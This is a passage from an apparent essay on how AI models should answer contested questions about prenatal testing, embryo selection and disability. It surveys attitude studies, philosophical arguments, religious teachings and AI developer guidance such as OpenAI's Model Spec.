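Researchers have compared Israel and Germany particularly closely because the memory of Nazi eugenics affects both countries but has led to very different attitudes. *Between social hypocrisy and social responsibility* (Hashiloni-Dolev and Raz, 2010) analysed 44 interviews with genetic counsellors from 2000 to 2003. Most of the German counsellors considered Nazi eugenics a reason to set moral limits on present-day genetics, and they were far more sensitive than the Israelis to criticism from disabled people. Many of the Israeli counsellors saw no connection between their work and Nazi crimes. Hashiloni-Dolev and Raz suggest that Germans drew a universal lesson about human dignity from the Holocaust, whereas Israelis drew one about the survival of the Jewish people.

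Nov-Klaiman, Frisman and colleagues (2022), in *Views on disability and prenatal testing among families with Down syndrome*, found that the contrast between Israeli and German doctors also appears among families who live with Down syndrome. They drew on 37 interviews with relatives and with representatives of Down syndrome organisations, 21 in Israel and 16 in Germany. An Israeli mother thought a friend "extremely irresponsible" for declining tests after seeing what had happened to her family. A German mother wondered why pregnant women who knew her child would want a scan for Down syndrome at all.

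There was also plenty of disagreement within each country. Ultra-Orthodox Israeli parents spoke of their children as special souls whom God had entrusted to chosen families. Some secular Israelis objected to the pursuit of perfection, while an Israeli activist said that whatever is preventable should be prevented. Several German parents valued testing because it had given them time to prepare, or to grieve before the birth instead of after it, but one German activist dismissed preparation as an excuse for selection. Parents in both countries rejected the cliché that children with Down syndrome are always sunny and sweet.

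Nov-Klaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast between the countries is idealised and that their sample is too small to generalise from. All the Israeli interviewees were Jewish, and the researchers recruited people as relatives or representatives, not as people with Down syndrome. Still, the interviews suggest that lived experience does not lead to one particular view of testing. An assistant cannot assume that a woman who already has a child with Down syndrome would welcome another, or that she would want to avoid having one.

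### How disabled people rate their lives

For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people in the United States. About 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. The paradox is that outsiders expect such lives to be bad. Satisfied people tended to describe a balance between body, mind and spirit, and a sense of being in control. Dissatisfied people often mentioned pain, fatigue or a loss of control over their bodies.

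Later studies found the same thing in more extreme conditions. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients* (Bruno et al., 2011) questioned French people who were conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their happiness, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. People who were doing badly may have been less likely to reply. The Nation reports that in a 2011 survey of 284 people with Down syndrome over the age of 12, 99% said they were happy with their lives. The researchers recruited them through Down syndrome organisations, so the figure probably describes well-supported people who can answer a questionnaire better than it describes everyone with the condition.

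In *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care*, Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 practising American physicians, and 82% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. The 54% figure does not show that the doctors are wrong, because disabled people rated their own lives while the doctors compared two groups. A group in which nearly half do not report a good life could well be worse off on average. Lucas (2007) gives another reason not to dismiss the doctors' view. In *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being*, he followed people in Germany and Britain before and after they became disabled and found that their life satisfaction fell and recovered little.

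Lucas's results do not settle the matter for embryos either, since someone born deaf has no memory of hearing. The evidence best supports the modest conclusion that many people with serious disabilities consider their lives good, and that a doctor who expects a bad life will often be wrong about an individual. The mere-difference view concerns how much of the remaining disadvantage comes from the impairment and how much from other people. It holds that disability does not by itself make a life worse.

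Limited contact may be one reason for the doctors' pessimism. *Society and the Not-so-New Genetics* (Wertz, 1997) reports that only 12% of American genetics professionals had extensive experience with support groups for disabled people. In a survey of 106 counsellors, described in *Australasian genetic counselors' attitudes toward disability* (Yanes, 2023), respondents were more comfortable with people with physical disabilities than with people with intellectual ones. Counsellors with personal experience of disability were more at ease with intellectual disability than the others were, and the discomfort seemed to come more from inexperience and a fear of speaking disrespectfully than from bias.

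*Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* reports that parents often receive little information about what life with a child with Down syndrome is like. Parents in the studies cited by *Development of Down Syndrome Research Over the Last Decades* complained of inaccurate and outdated counselling, which some found too negative and others too optimistic. Neither a list of possible heart defects and delays nor a set of cheerful family stories would therefore be a complete answer for the woman with the screening result.

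### What disabled people think of selection

A disabled person can be content with their life and still hope that their child won't have the same condition. The clearest figures come from deaf people. Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (2001), in *Prenatal diagnosis for inherited deafness*, surveyed 644 deaf people in the UK, 143 who were hard of hearing or had lost their hearing, and 527 hearing people with a deaf parent or child.

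| | Deaf | Hard of hearing or deafened | Hearing relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would consider a prenatal test for deafness | 21% | 39% | 49% |
| Would consider ending the pregnancy if the fetus was deaf | 6% | 11% | 16% |

Deaf people were less interested in testing than their hearing relatives, and few in any group would consider an abortion because of deafness. Only 2% of the deaf respondents said they would consider ending a pregnancy because the fetus could *hear*. In an earlier, smaller survey by the same team (Middleton et al., 1998), 55% of 87 deaf adults thought genetic testing would do more harm than good. The team recruited them at a conference on Deaf culture, where attendees were likely to be strongly attached to the signing community.

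The Deaf couple in our third question are therefore asking for something that few deaf people in these surveys wanted. The comparison is imperfect, because many people see choosing between embryos as a much smaller step than ending a pregnancy, and a couple could hope for a deaf child without being willing to have an abortion to get one. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Wanting Babies Like Themselves, Some Parents Choose Genetic Defects* cites a survey of 190 American clinics offering embryo tests, of which 3% reported having used them to select an embryo *for* a disability. The figure counts clinics, so it doesn't show how many couples asked or how many of them were deaf.

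People who share a diagnosis also disagree about screening. Boardman, Young and Griffiths (2018), in *Impairment Experiences, Identity and Attitudes Towards Genetic Screening*, surveyed 82 adults with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and interviewed 15. People with type II, which begins early and is more severe, were less likely to support screening and more likely to view their condition positively. Those with milder types, whose symptoms began later or fluctuated, were more supportive of screening before conception, during pregnancy and after birth. Perhaps people who have always had a condition build their lives around it, while those who develop it later experience it as a loss.

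Organisations also take different positions. A 1998 statement from the disability movement, published by the Independent Living Institute, argues that most people with genetic impairments can lead lives "fully worth living". It also says that most disabled people acquire their impairments through accident or illness, so even perfect selection would not remove the need for society to adapt, and it warns of a new and subtler eugenics. In *Supporting antenatal screening and reproductive choice*, Genetic Alliance UK, a charity for people with genetic conditions, supports informed choice about screening, takes no position on what anyone should decide, and sees no conflict between supporting such choice and disabled people's rights.

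There is less evidence on newer technologies. For its 2024 report *From Fetal Surgery to Gene Editing*, the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, took comments from bioethicists, patient advocates and groups including the National Down Syndrome Congress and Little People of America. Such comments are a good source of arguments, but they can't show how common each view is. Large surveys of disabled people on polygenic embryo screening or embryo editing are still rare, and a developer should not substitute the opinions of whichever organisation is easiest to find.

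### What Down syndrome figures can and cannot show

What people do might be a better guide to their values than what they say, and it differs between countries. *Estimation of the number of people with Down syndrome in Europe* (de Graaf, Buckley and Skotko, 2021) estimates that terminations because of Down syndrome reduced births of babies with the condition between 2011 and 2015 by 54% across Europe, 83% in Spain and 0% in Malta. The same team's earlier estimate for the United States in 2007 was 30%.

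These percentages are often confused with the share of women who end the pregnancy *after a diagnosis*, which is usually much higher. Natoli and colleagues (2012), in *Prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome*, reviewed American studies and found an average of 67% in those covering whole populations. In Denmark the share is above 95%, according to Zhang (2020), in *The Last Children of Down Syndrome*. A simple formula connects the two kinds of figure. If we leave miscarriages aside, the reduction in births is approximately

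$$R = u \times d \times t$$

where $u$ is the share of women with an affected pregnancy who accept screening, $d$ is the share of those who go on to receive a diagnosis, and $t$ is the share of diagnosed pregnancies that end in termination. Suppose that in one country 90% accept screening, 90% of those receive a diagnosis, and 95% of diagnosed pregnancies end in termination. Births fall by 77%. If only 45% accept screening in another country and everything else is the same, births fall by 38%. Women who receive a diagnosis act in exactly the same way in both countries, yet one appears twice as opposed to Down syndrome as the other.

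All three factors depend on more than values.

Malta prohibited abortion during the period that de Graaf and colleagues studied, so its figure of zero does not show what Maltese women would have chosen, and some may have had abortions abroad that the figures missed. Israeli law explicitly permits abortion because of a fetal condition. Germany removed that ground in 1996, although a doctor can still approve a termination to protect the woman's health. JDCC's *The Abortion Conundrum* reports that in Israel, terminations after week 23 because of birth defects rose from 175 in 2000 to 302 in 2017, while the total number of abortions stayed level or fell slightly. Better scans late in pregnancy could explain this rise without any change in attitudes.

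**Price and services.** Denmark has offered free screening to every pregnant woman since 2004, and nearly all accept it. The Netherlands made the newer blood test available to all pregnant women in 2017 for about €175, and 42% took it in the first year. Yet most Dutch people in the Ipsos survey supported editing embryos against severe conditions. The low uptake may reflect the price, the way midwives introduced the test, or a relaxed view of Down syndrome, and we can't tell from the uptake figure alone how much each mattered. Support after birth matters too. In 2018 Israel began paying the full disabled child allowance to all parents of children with Down syndrome, which makes continuing a pregnancy more affordable.

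A test offered as a routine part of a check-up takes less thought to accept than one that requires a separate appointment. *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on and experiences with non-invasive prenatal testing*, a review, found that British professionals saw less need for written consent to the blood test than to an invasive one. Professionals can also influence who receives a diagnosis. If doctors discourage invasive tests for women who would continue the pregnancy, as a quarter of the Polish geneticists would, those women are not counted and $t$ rises, even though no woman has changed her mind.

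Even where no doctor interferes, women who know they would continue the pregnancy have less reason to accept an invasive test. The Danish figure therefore describes women who chose diagnosis. It would be wrong to tell the woman in our second question that 95% of women "like her" end the pregnancy. If she asks what others do, an assistant should say which women the figure covers and in which country.

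### The people missing from the average

Most surveys that a developer might use to represent a country include very few of the people whom selection concerns most. About 417,000 people with Down syndrome live in Europe, fewer than one in 1,500 of its inhabitants, so a random sample of 1,000 Europeans would on average include less than one of them. Real samples represent disabled people even less well, because spoken telephone interviews exclude many deaf people and are difficult for many people with an intellectual disability. SIENNA's questionnaire had questions about age, education, work, parenthood and religion, but none about whether the respondent was disabled. Its background questions mention disability only as an example of why someone might not be working. Nobody can therefore use the survey to check whether disabled people shared the prediction made about them.

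A larger sample would not solve the problem. Suppose a condition affects 0.5% of the population, and 90% of those who have it oppose a practice, compared with 30% of everyone else. National opposition would be 30.3%, and it would change by less than half a percentage point if everyone with the condition reversed their view. As in Wu and Bodhwani's example, an assistant could match national opinion almost perfectly and still misrepresent this group completely. Feedback from ordinary users or raters has the same problem, and disabled raters may judge a model's replies about disability differently from other raters.

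Researchers can recruit disabled people directly. Columbia Psychiatry's *Disability Inclusion in Precision Medicine Research* describes an American survey that 1,294 disabled people completed in English, Spanish or American Sign Language. Respondents included deaf, blind and autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities. The survey was about taking part in medical research, which 89% supported, but the same method would work for questions about embryo selection. Parents and carers can answer for people who cannot complete a questionnaire, though the Israeli and German interviews show how much relatives' answers depend on where they live.

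Even with direct recruitment, a developer would still have to decide how much these answers should count. If an assistant weighted answers strictly by each group's share of the population, people with Down syndrome would have almost no influence over its replies about Down syndrome. Giving them more influence is a moral choice that no survey can justify by itself. As Wertz wrote of her own results, surveys "cannot tell us what is right". A single "disability perspective" would also be inaccurate, given how differently deaf people, or adults with spinal muscular atrophy, answered the same questions. An assistant replying to the woman with the screening result could report what people with Down syndrome say about their lives and what parents describe as hard, and mention that the most positive figures come from families in touch with support organisations.

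## Separating factual disputes from moral ones

"A child with Down syndrome will suffer" sounds like a medical prediction, but the speaker may be using "suffer" in a very broad sense or giving a reason to end a pregnancy. An assistant that treats the whole sentence as opinion may leave a medical error uncorrected, while treating it all as an error would present a moral view as medical fact.

### Fact, concept or value

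Four steps are enough to sort most disputed claims:

1. Complete the claim. Who is affected, compared with whom, how badly and how often?
2. Take out the disputed word and put in what each side means by it. If the two sides then agree, they were arguing about a concept. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends a test like this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011).
3. Ask whether any observation could settle what remains. If so, that part is factual, even if nobody has made the observation yet.
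4. Imagine that both sides accept all the same facts. Anything they still disagree about is a question of value.

An assistant may correct a mistake of fact, however sincerely the person believes it. If a concept is causing the trouble, the assistant must say which meaning it is using. It should represent a disputed value by setting out the main answers and the reasons their supporters give. Completing the claim about Down syndrome produces at least five different claims:

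| What the speaker may mean | Kind of claim | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every child with Down syndrome spends much of their life in pain or distress | Fact | Correct it. Many people with the condition say they are happy |
| The child is more likely than others to need heart surgery and will learn more slowly | Fact | Confirm it. About half are born with a heart defect, and learning varies a great deal |
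| Other people will treat the child badly | Fact about a society | Say what is known about the country, including schools and support |
| The child will miss out on things, and missing out is suffering | Concept | Point out that "suffering" here means fewer opportunities, not distress |
| It would be wrong to have the child | Value | Present the main moral views |

The same treatment applies to claims from the other side. "People with Down syndrome are always happy" is also a factual error.

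The slanted counselling that Wertz criticised can consist entirely of correct facts. *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing* (Asch, 2003) describes a study of what genetic counsellors told families about Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. Parents already raising a child with one of these conditions heard mostly about school, play and relationships, while prospective parents heard mostly about medical complications. Asch argues that both groups needed both kinds of information. A developer could check an assistant for this slant by asking it to describe Down syndrome once for a pregnant woman and once for the parent of a newborn. The two answers should describe the condition in the same way, even though their practical advice should differ.

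Some claims don't fit the procedure neatly. Biologists can confirm that an embryo is a living human organism, but "an embryo is a person" also uses a disputed concept. People choose between definitions of "person" partly because of the protection they think embryos deserve, so replacing the word doesn't end the argument. The belief that the soul enters the body on a particular day is a factual claim, but no observation could test it. An assistant has no grounds for correcting such a belief and should represent it as it would a value.

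### Who is better off

People usually mention suffering to argue that parents should choose a different embryo for the child's sake. That claim faces the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s.

Suppose the Deaf couple have one embryo that will be deaf and one that will be hearing, and they transfer the first. Choosing the other embryo would not have spared their child deafness, because that embryo would have become a different person. So if the child's life is worth living, the choice has not made that child worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that the puzzle arises because many people believe that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Courts have faced the same puzzle in "wrongful life" suits, in which a child claims damages because doctors failed to warn the parents about a condition such as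 Down syndrome or hereditary deafness. Most courts have refused these claims because the child would not exist without the negligence.

Philosophers have responded in several ways. David Boonin accepts that such choices aren't wrong, surprising as that may seem. Others reject the idea that a bad choice must be bad for someone, and say it is worse if a less happy person exists in place of a happier one. A third group argues that parents can wrong a child without making the child worse off. Still others judge the parents' motives and attitudes instead of the consequences.

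Parfit compared two medical programmes. One treats a condition in pregnant women that would otherwise disable the child. The other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving. The first helps children who would have been born anyway, while the second leads to different children being born. Parfit thought the programmes were equally worthwhile if they prevented the same number of disabilities. Anyone who agrees with him will think that embryo selection can be as valuable as a cure.

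The problem doesn't arise in the same way for gene editing, which changes an embryo that could have developed without the change. If a disease makes life so painful that it isn't worth living, many philosophers would say the child has been harmed, although David Heyd denies that we can compare any life with never existing. The argument concerns only the future child, but the choice can still help or harm the parents, their other children and disabled people alive today.

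An assistant should therefore avoid telling the Deaf couple that choosing the hearing embryo would benefit "the deaf child". It can say that a child from that embryo would probably hear. But it needn't correct every parent who wants "our child" to be healthy, since they may mean whichever child they have.

### Procreative beneficence and reproductive liberty

In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), Julian Savulescu wrote that couples *should* select the child with the best expected life, including by selecting for genes unrelated to disease, such as those that affect intelligence. In 2009, he and Guy Kahane restated the principle as a "significant moral reason" that other reasons can outweigh, including the parents' own interests and harm to other people. The principle fits the non-identity problem well because it doesn't depend on any child being made better off. Under it, the couple with five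 embryos would have to consider everything that might affect how a life goes, rather than just choose the highest IQ score, and allow for how little a polygenic score reveals.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu moves from having *some* reason to want the best for one's children to having an obligation to produce the best child possible. Even excellent parents don't do everything that would be best for their children. Sparrow also objects that the principle can make parents complicit in oppression, since in a racist society the child with the best prospects may be the one with the lightest skin. Savulescu and Kahane can reply that a reason is not an absolute duty, and that parents also have reason not to reinforce injustice. This makes the principle more plausible but less useful, because a couple with a reason of unknown weight,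 which other reasons might outweigh, still don't know which embryo to transfer.

Reproductive liberty concerns who should decide. John Robertson, an American legal scholar, argued in *Children of Choice* (1994) that there should be a strong presumption that people are free to make their own reproductive decisions, and that anyone who wants to restrict them must show substantial harm. He used the non-identity problem to argue that these decisions rarely harm the resulting child. A person can accept both liberty and procreative beneficence, as Savulescu does when he says that others may try to persuade parents but not coerce them.

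One difficulty for the argument from liberty is that many private choices can together affect a whole society. In parts of Asia, families who preferred sons used prenatal tests to avoid having daughters, which produced a large surplus of boys. Widespread testing may also make it harder to refuse a test. Defenders of liberty can answer that a demonstrated harm justifies a specific restriction, and that better support for disabled children would give parents more freedom than a ban on testing. Liberty alone also doesn't help a couple who ask what they ought to consider, because it only addresses who should make the decision.

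### The expressivist objection

The expressivist objection comes largely from a two-year project at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. The Hastings Center's *Disability Rights Critique of Prenatal Genetic Testing* (1999) describes one worry as being that testing lets a judgement about a trait replace a judgement about a person. Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch, who led the project, divided the wider critique into the claim that selective abortion after testing is morally problematic and the claim that misinformation drives it. Better counselling could correct the misinformation, but the moral claim would remain even if every parent were perfectly informed.

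Asch aimed the objection at the professionals and institutions that promote testing, and she rejected critics' frequent reading of it as an accusation against parents. She supported abortion rights and said that outsiders should not judge prospective parents' decisions or treat them as messages. She also opposed official lists of conditions serious enough to test for, because deaf people would learn what society thinks of them from a list that included deafness but not some "trivial" trait. But if nobody may draw up a list, it is hard to see on what grounds a clinic could refuse to test for IQ.

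The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock replied that a society can try to prevent disability and provide for disabled people at the same time. Prenatal screening became more common in the United States in the same period that the country passed the Americans with Disabilities Act. Asch found Steinbock's view plausible for a society that considered having a disability as respectable as not having one, but she didn't think she lived in such a society.

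Campbell and Stramondo (2023), in *Expressed Ableism*, agree with much of the concern but think the usual argument fails. If "sending a message" means trying to communicate something, few parents do it. If it means revealing contempt for disabled people, many parents have other motives, such as the cost of care or fear about what will happen to the child after they die. Campbell and Stramondo propose two narrower arguments:

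- People have a moral reason to avoid an action that others will see as contemptuous of disabled people, if this is likely to have bad consequences for disabled people.
- Selecting against disability is objectionable when contempt or prejudice really is the motive. Their example is a parent who worries that a child with Down syndrome would make it harder to fit in at the country club.

The argument from consequences depends on whether selection leads people to treat disabled people worse. The predictions in SIENNA's survey can't settle this factual question. *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection* offers a different explanation, that a demeaning judgement may wrong disabled people because it denies them equal standing. The paper says this explanation also has important limits.

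An English case shows how hard it is to turn the objection into law. Heidi Crowter, a woman with Down syndrome, challenged the rule that allows abortion for serious fetal disability after the usual time limit. In 2022 the Court of Appeal accepted that the law could upset people with Down syndrome and lead them to believe that others value their lives less, but held that this perception alone did not violate their rights.

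### Is disability bad in itself?

Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, contrasts her mere-difference view with what she calls the "bad-difference" view, that disability would considerably reduce well-being even without stigma and social barriers. She complains that critics often caricature her position. She allows that disabled people suffer harm, that disability is a disadvantage in some contexts and that it tends to make lives go worse in present societies. She denies only that disability by itself makes lives go worse.

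Kahane and Savulescu's welfarist account, published in 2009, defines a disability as a stable feature of a person's body or mind that significantly lowers their well-being in their circumstances, leaving aside the effects of prejudice. On this definition, a disability is always bad for the person who has it, but it is an open question whether deafness is a disability, and the answer could vary from one person or place to another. Barnes considers deafness clearly a disability, and for her the open question is whether it makes life worse.

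Part of this dispute is therefore about a concept, and step 2 of the procedure shows how much. Without the word "disability", the two sides can ask whether being deaf lowers well-being when nobody is prejudiced against deaf people. They may still disagree. Better data on deaf people's lives would help, but they would also have to decide what well-being consists of and which disadvantages count as society's fault. For example, they might disagree about whether a theatre that can't afford captions is treating deaf people unjustly. *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* defines the mere-difference view in terms of how society *ought* to treat disabled people, so the definition already includes a moral judgement.

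Critics have a powerful objection to the view that deafness is merely a difference, since it seems to imply that parents could deafen a hearing baby without doing anything wrong. Barnes answers that causing disability can be wrong for several reasons, such as lack of consent or what parents owe their children, and that no single reason has to explain every case. Kahane and Savulescu, in *Disability and mere difference*, reply that her reasons don't explain why we are so sure that deafening the baby is wrong. *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* also concludes that Barnes has not defeated the objection. The objection has much less force against the Deaf couple, since choosing an embryo doesn't take away anyone's hearing.

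Barnes also argues for listening to disabled people because majorities have often dismissed what marginalised groups said about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and have often been wrong in ways that did serious harm. She thinks rejecting disability activists' account takes more than an intuition, though she doesn't claim they are infallible. Asch adds that nondisabled people easily miss that hearing music may be good without its absence being bad for someone, particularly someone who never lost it. The bioethicist Peter Singer would respond that some limits remain in any society, since a person paralysed below the waist cannot explore untracked wilderness however accessible the buildings are.

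### Mastery over children

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, thinks the main problem with enhancement is the parents' attitude, which he calls a "drive to mastery". In his view, good parents accept children as gifts and remain open to qualities that nobody planned, an attitude the theologian William F. May called "openness to the unbidden". Sandel also thinks parents must help their children develop, and he accepts medical treatment because it allows a child's natural capacities to flourish.

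That exception doesn't clearly cover selection. A surgeon who repairs a baby's heart helps that baby, whereas a couple who reject an embryo with a disease gene choose another possible child. If Sandel's defence of healing depends on helping a particular child, even ordinary testing for cystic fibrosis falls outside it. Another objection is that parents also try to control children through tutoring and sports training. Sandel accepts the comparison but concludes that high-pressure parenting is objectionable too. His argument is most relevant to the couple considering IQ predictions, who might ask themselves how they would feel if the child turned out to be average. This gives them a reason to examine their expectations, but they might still order the test afterwards.

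In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was concerned that children can argue with their parents about their upbringing and rebel against it, but cannot do the same with a genetic decision made before birth. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* quotes his fear that an enhanced person will no longer feel like the "undivided author of his own life". He would still accept interventions against extreme conditions, where we can presume that the future person would agree.

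Sandel rejects one common version of this argument because no child chooses their own genes, and without a planning parent, chance decides them. New Humanist similarly points out that earlier generations' decisions always shape the world and the bodies we inherit. A defender of Habermas can reply that chance has no intentions, and that living with bad luck differs from living with someone else's plan. Whether enhanced children would feel that difference is partly a factual question, and nobody yet has evidence from adults whose parents chose them by polygenic score. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, tries to explain why such objections appeal to so many people, but concludes that they don't justify prohibiting selection, which even someone who shares the unease can accept.

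### Catholic, Islamic, Jewish and Chinese positions

Religious users may ask what their tradition teaches, and an assistant can usually answer that as a question of fact. It should name the authority behind the teaching and mention serious disagreement.

The Catholic Church has the clearest central teaching. *Donum Vitae*, a Vatican instruction from 1987, permits prenatal diagnosis that aims to protect or heal the fetus and condemns testing with a view to abortion. *Dignitas Personae* (2008) rejects IVF and treats embryo testing followed by the destruction of rejected embryos as equivalent to abortion. In principle, it permits gene therapy that affects only the patient's own body, but it rejects genetic enhancement. Under this teaching, the woman with the screening result may seek a diagnosis if she wants it in order to prepare. Catholics disagree among themselves, though. Norman Ford, an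 Australian priest and philosopher, argued that a human individual begins about two weeks after fertilisation, and many lay Catholics accept IVF and legal abortion. An assistant should therefore distinguish the Church's teaching from what individual Catholics believe.

Islam has no equivalent central authority. Many jurists rely on a saying of the Prophet that the soul enters the fetus after 120 days. In 1990 the Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca permitted abortion before that point if the parents request it and a committee of specialists confirms a severe, untreatable malformation. After 120 days, it permitted abortion only to save the woman's life. Jurists disagree about which conditions are severe enough. The legal schools also differ about early abortion. Many Maliki jurists forbid it from conception, while some Hanafi jurists allow it for good reason until the 120th day. Many authorities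 accept embryo testing for serious disease if the egg and sperm come from a married couple. Selection for a preferred trait is much harder to justify, and scholars who oppose it often cite a Qur'anic verse against altering God's creation.

In Jewish law, the Mishnah puts a woman's life before the fetus's during a dangerous birth, and the Talmud describes an embryo in its first 40 days as "mere water". Two leading twentieth-century Orthodox rabbis nevertheless disagreed about abortion for Tay-Sachs, a disease that kills in early childhood. Eliezer Waldenberg permitted it as late as the seventh month, while Moshe Feinstein prohibited it. Many Orthodox authorities are more lenient about embryos outside the womb and allow couples to select against serious disease. The Conservative movement's law committee permitted abortion for severe fetal defects in 1983. Dor Yeshorim, an Orthodox screening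 programme, avoids the issue by testing young people before they marry and telling prospective couples only whether they are a suitable match.

No single text represents a Chinese position. The Maternal and Infant Health Care Law of 1994 required doctors to advise termination if they found a serious genetic disease or defect, although termination needed the woman's consent. Confucian writings emphasise the continuation of the family, which may make parents more willing to select a healthy child. But the *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that we must not injure our bodies because they come from our parents, and a Confucian could cite this as a reason not to alter genes. In *A Confucian Reflection on Genetic Enhancement* (2010), Ruiping Fan agrees with Sandel that children are gifts, but regards them as gifts from the ancestors. He therefore judges each enhancement by whether it suits Confucian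 virtues and family life. Jing-Bao Nie's *Behind the Silence* (2005) documents how widely people in China differ about abortion and warns against mistaking official policy for a shared culture.

### Which views an assistant should present

An assistant that tried to include every view would have to include the view that disabled people should not exist. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer doesn't reliably exclude that view, because any answer with enough public support qualifies, and in a sufficiently prejudiced country this one would have it. The Deaf couple's wish for a deaf child might not qualify anywhere, since few people share it.

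John Rawls used the word "reasonable" differently in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free people who think carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion and morality, because evidence is complex, concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly from having lived different lives. A reasonable person recognises this, offers others terms of cooperation that they could accept, and doesn't use the state to force a whole religion or philosophy on them. By this standard, even a view with few supporters can be reasonable, depending on how they treat people who disagree. A Catholic who refuses embryo testing and a Deaf couple who want to use it can both be reasonable.

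Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that developers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse for their own reasons, rather than the true moral theory to build into their systems. He considers three ways of finding such principles. Developers could look for an overlapping consensus, of which human rights may be the best global example. They could ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, or they could combine people's views through a fair procedure such as voting.

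These methods help more with deciding how an assistant should behave than with the moral question itself. A Catholic and a supporter of procreative beneficence could agree that an assistant should tell the truth about Down syndrome, describe both their views fairly and avoid pressuring a pregnant woman, and still disagree about abortion.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, could help limit what an assistant presents as open to debate. More than 190 parties have joined it, though the United States has signed without ratifying it. The convention binds governments, not AI companies. It calls for respect for disabled people "as part of human diversity" and requires governments to combat stereotypes about them. An assistant that followed these principles would not present "people with Down syndrome are a burden on society" as one side of a balanced debate.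 If a user expressed that view, the assistant could explain it and its history without endorsing it.

The convention doesn't settle whether parents may select, because its text never mentions prenatal testing. In 2017, the UN committee that monitors it criticised the United Kingdom for allowing abortion specifically because of fetal impairment. In 2018, the committee joined the UN's women's rights committee in calling for access to safe and legal abortion. A government could try to satisfy both positions by setting the same time limit for abortion in every pregnancy. The Holy See supported much of the convention but refused to sign because the text mentions reproductive health. A limit based on the convention should therefore protect the standing of disabled people without excluding any choice open to the woman in the second question.

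A critic can object that whoever draws this boundary imposes their own values. Rawls, for example, wrote in a footnote to *Political Liberalism* that any reasonable balance of political values would give women a right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. He later said that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument. If Rawls could confuse a reasonable view with his own, a company's policy team could too. Even a careful team would face this problem, because a person who believes that abortion kills a child may not accept that the decision belongs to the woman, and an assistant that always describes it as her decision takes a side in that dispute.

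One reply is that every answer excludes something. An assistant that presents only the most common opinion leaves out minority views, and one that presents only medical facts still has to decide which facts matter. Developers therefore cannot avoid drawing a line, but that doesn't justify any particular line. A better reply is to exclude as little as possible. A developer can rule out false factual claims, contempt for disabled people, and calls to force women to have tests or abortions, and still include every moral position described above. When a user asks about the law, the assistant would also include opposition to legal abortion, even though Rawls once thought one form of it unreasonable.

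The developer can also publish the boundary with its reasons and ask disability organisations and religious bodies to challenge it. People whose views fall outside the boundary may still call it an imposition. It does rest on a value judgement, that disabled people have equal standing, and the developer should say so instead of describing the boundary as neutral.

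## Giving everyone the same default answer

A developer who rules out false, contemptuous or coercive replies to the woman with the screening result still has many acceptable ones left, and has to pick one in advance.

### Three kinds of default

If the default is a recommendation, the assistant tells the woman what it thinks she should do, such as have amniocentesis and continue the pregnancy whatever it shows. If the default is a balanced survey, the assistant gives her an Overton-pluralistic reply, with the main options and the reasons people give for each. If the default is information without moral comment, the assistant explains what the result means, how the diagnostic tests work, how much time she has and where she can find support.

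A recommendation is clear, but it will be wrong according to the values of many women who receive it. A survey of moral views may feel academic to someone who has just had frightening news. Plain information can leave her without help on the hardest part of her question, and the developer still has to choose which facts come first.

An assistant should also treat medical recommendations differently from moral ones. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advises against ending a pregnancy based on a blood screening alone. An assistant can firmly recommend waiting for a diagnosis before doing anything irreversible, because that advice is sound whatever the woman believes about abortion or disability. Once a diagnosis is confirmed, advice about what to do next holds only if she shares the values behind it.

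### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, released with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that approaching contested questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it.

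A default is "stronger" here if only an explicit instruction can change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes such defaults, which include truthfulness and objectivity, from those that context can change, such as tone. If ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations that the woman goes to Mass, it may use that to choose its tone or offer a relevant fact, but it should not quietly omit an option she never asked it to omit.

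OpenAI justifies this restraint by arguing that if it trained models to follow only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its published examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves of supplying the plan and disapproves of demanding an ethical justification first. By the same reasoning, when a couple asks how IQ predictions for embryos work, an assistant should explain them, including how little they reveal, without lecturing the couple on designer babies.

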